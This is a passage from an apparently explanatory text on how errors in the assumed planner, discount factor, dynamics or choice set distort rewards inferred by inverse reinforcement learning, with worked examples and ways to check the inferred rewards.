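Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors three common planners tolerate if the analyst knows the expert's exact policy. One is the *maximum-entropy* planner, which adds a bonus for keeping actions random. The soft Bellman planner that Reddy and colleagues used to model experts with false beliefs is an example. With a bonus weight of 1, an expert who plans this way prefers a junction with two onward routes worth 3 each to a single route worth 3.5.

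| Assumed planner | When the inferred best policies are right | When the whole ranking of policies is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | Only if the model is exactly right | Almost never, even with the right model |
| Noisy rationality | If the best actions are always the most likely ones | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

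Assuming noisy rationality is safer than assuming perfect planning. Suppose that at every point Nora has some chance of taking each available step, but takes the best one more often than any other. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality will then infer a reward function that gives the correct best route, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because their most common action is the wrong one.

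The analyst can also use any positive β without changing the inferred ranking. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high is risky, but their analysts saw only a few choices, any of which could be a slip. Here the analyst knows exactly how often the expert takes each action.

None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. In their 2023 paper, they had expected a discount factor close to the right one to give similar policies.

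The reason is potential shaping. On Nora's street, the tea shop to the left of square 2 is worth 4, and the bookshop three steps to the right is worth 10. If she also received a reward of −400 for entering square 4 and 500 for leaving it, the two would cancel at a discount factor of 0.8, and she would behave exactly as before. An analyst who assumes 0.8 therefore cannot tell this reward function from the one with only the shop rewards.

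If her discount factor is really 0.79, the better shop depends on which set of rewards she has. With the extra cost and payment, going on to the bookshop from square 3 is worth −400 + 0.79 × 510 ≈ 2.9. Discounted back to square 2, that is 2.3, so tea is better. With the ordinary rewards, the bookshop is worth 6.2 from square 2 and is the better choice. So an error of 0.01 in the discount factor leaves the analyst unable to tell which shop she should visit.

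Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose Nora gains 1,000 whenever a step on ice succeeds and loses 9,000 whenever she slips. If 90 per cent of steps succeed, these rewards average zero and don't affect her behaviour. If only 89 per cent succeed, she loses an average of 100 per step. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the dynamics, even for a single action in a single state, also rules out a guarantee better than 0.5.

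An arbitrarily small difference between an expert's action probabilities and the model's, for any reason, can reverse the inferred ranking. This holds for noisy rationality, maximum entropy and every other planner that responds smoothly to changes in reward. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who values abstaining 0.01 more than smoking abstains 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less abstains 49.75 per cent of the time, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

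This example is less alarming than the theorem suggests, because someone so close to indifferent loses little from the wrong advice. It would be more serious if a bias masked a strong preference. Requiring the rewards to have some minimum size does not restore the guarantee, because large shaping terms can meet that requirement without affecting behaviour.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

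Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward errors by distance and for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, when shaping and reshuffling usually mean that many fit equally well. They call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it typically holds.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They treat ambiguity about the reward function as a separate problem, and they use distance because the analyst may not know where the inferred rewards will be used. Some environment can always turn a small difference in rewards into a large loss. They also warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

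The theorems do not contradict each other. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and seek a guarantee that holds for the worst one. Hong and colleagues use experiments in which almost everything about the reward is known. On their grids, only the value of the goal was uncertain, so the analyst could not add a penalty of 400 in one place and a reward of 500 in another. The two papers also use different measures of error. If the analyst confuses a preference of 0.01 for abstaining with a preference of 0.01 for smoking, Hong and colleagues count this as an excellent estimate, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error.

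Skalse and Abate accept that some of their negative results may not hold if the analyst can rule out enough reward functions. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. But the expert's actual reward function must satisfy the restriction.

An analyst who is uncertain about one or two values in an otherwise known reward function can often expect the error to grow gradually as the model gets worse. Eva's case is like this, and her rewards are ordinary, but the estimate was still wrong enough to cause a harmful swap. An analyst who lets a neural network assign any reward to any transition has much less protection, because the network can use large rewards that cancel out under the assumed model.

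### Options the expert never considered

An analyst can model the expert's planning correctly and still infer the wrong reward by misjudging which options the expert considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

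To find which errors of this kind do the most harm, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal. Each person chose the best route from a limited set. The robot inferred rewards once using the person's real set of options and once using a wrong set. The table shows the average true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, over 24 trials for each kind of error. A negative loss means the wrong set helped. The "best route" is the best one in either set.

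| Did the person consider the best route? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and some extra ones | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and some extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's options and some extra ones | 2.06 |

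The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The losses of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would choose the same route from either set.

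The average of 2.06 comes largely from a few very bad cases, the worst of which reached 24.7. These can happen when the person chooses the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot compares that choice only with better ones. For example, a person might have to choose between a long route through a lot of lava and another through slightly more, and take the first. If the robot thinks they rejected several shorter routes with less lava, it concludes that they prefer lava and longer routes.

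Even a small, natural difference between the two sets can mislead the robot. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. It treated the person's failure to take this route as evidence about their preferences, which led to a loss of 0.67.

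Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But assuming too many options can also mislead a robot, as in the peanut mistake. A robot that assumed the shopper had seen only the expensive packet would have learned nothing from the purchase, which is better than learning something false. The error is easiest to notice when the robot has assumed too few options and someone chooses one it had ruled out. The researchers recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default behaviour.

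### Missing information and unfinished plans

Steinhardt and Evans list several other ways an analyst can misread behaviour. If the analyst wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action, the person may appear to have a strong reason for avoiding it. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe in it, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them.

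Even deciding what counts as an action can require assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If a program labels the pilot's response as an ordinary action, the analyst will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants. The analyst can't tell from the video whether the label is right, because it doesn't show what happened in the pilot's mind.

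Long plans are especially hard to interpret from short records. A student may read course notes online most days to pass an exam and get an internship. The website's records would show the reading but probably not the exam or the internship, so an analyst might infer that the student reads the notes for pleasure. The analyst would then predict that the student would keep reading them even if there were an easier way to get the internship.

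Companies often have short records of many people instead of a long record of each one. Such data can hide what individuals are doing. If support for a candidate rises by 2 percentage points between two polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6 per cent may have switched to them while 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, two people who behave differently today may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

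Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix these problems. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying particular attention to predictions closely tied to the person's goal, such as what the student does after the exam.

### Checking an inferred reward function

An analyst can look for these errors before anyone acts on the inferred rewards. An easy first step is to fit the same behaviour with several plausible planners and compare the results. For Eva's choice, discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 imply that the later prize is worth less than 4, 2.04 and 1.23 respectively. Only a factor of 0.9 makes the offer of 1.5 clearly worth accepting, so the decision depends on an untested assumption. The comparison should focus on the decisions that follow from each reward function, because the reward values can differ without changing any decision.

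Steinhardt and Evans made such a comparison for the person who left a tedious task until the last day. The model that allowed only for noise came to assign a high probability to the person not caring about finishing, but the one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never did. An analyst comparing the two would have had a warning by day six, without waiting to see whether the person did the task.

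Agreement between planners is weaker evidence, because they may share a mistake. All three estimates for Eva assume that she knew about the later prize. If she didn't, we can't infer its value from her choice. When planners disagree, choosing the one that best predicts behaviour is also unsafe. Shah and colleagues found that the planner that best predicted their simulated experts' behaviour led to almost worthless inferred rewards.

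The analyst can test the planner more directly using tasks with known rewards. For example, the analyst could offer Eva one token now or more tokens in two steps. If she starts to wait when the later offer reaches four tokens, her discount factor is 1/√4 = 0.5. With enough repeated choices, the analyst could also estimate the KL divergence in the bound by Hong and colleagues, because the true reward is known.

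However, Eva may not care about the tokens, or may be more patient with tokens than with the prizes. The test also has to include choices that the suspected bias would affect. If all the tokens arrived immediately, an analyst with the wrong discount factor would still predict her choices perfectly.

The analyst can also test the inferred rewards in a changed environment, but some changes won't expose a wrong model. Suppose the later prize is now only one step away, and Eva can still take 1 immediately. She waits, because the prize is now worth 1.5 to her. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the prize is worth more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Together with the earlier limit, this puts its value between 1.11 and 1.23, so the wrong model passes the test and its false estimate looks more precise.

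A different offer would expose the error. Eva still waits when she can take 1.4 immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, this implies that the prize is worth more than 1.56, which contradicts the earlier limit of 1.23. Something in the model must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show whether it is the discount factor or something else, such as a change in what Eva wants.

Inferred rewards can also fail in a new environment even when the model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the three common planners can guarantee that rewards carry over to different dynamics or a different discount factor. Suppose that on a slippery floor, an attempt to go right leads right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives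 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert's behaviour on this floor cannot distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every attempt leads straight right, the first reward function favours going right and the second discourages it.

For some people, a wrong model of what they value would pass any number of these tests. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a stop-smoking treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks or convinced that he would start again. A reward function in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many situations. They conclude that standard IRL would not infer his true values even from endless random changes to his circumstances.

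If several models survive the tests but disagree, the analyst can keep them all and let an assistant act alone only when all of them lead to the same recommendation. With the three discount factors above, the assistant could safely swap Eva's prize for one worth 5, because her prize is worth at most 4 under every model. It should ask her before swapping it for one worth 1.5. Her answer will be more useful if she has had time to think. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices reflect their values better when they have consulted experts or tried the options first, but add that it is still difficult to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

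Keeping several models protects Eva only if one of them is close enough to the truth. If her discount factor were 0.4, the prize could be worth up to 6.25 to her and still fit her original choice, so the swap for 5 could harm her. The analyst could add more models to cover such cases, but the assistant would then have to ask her more often.
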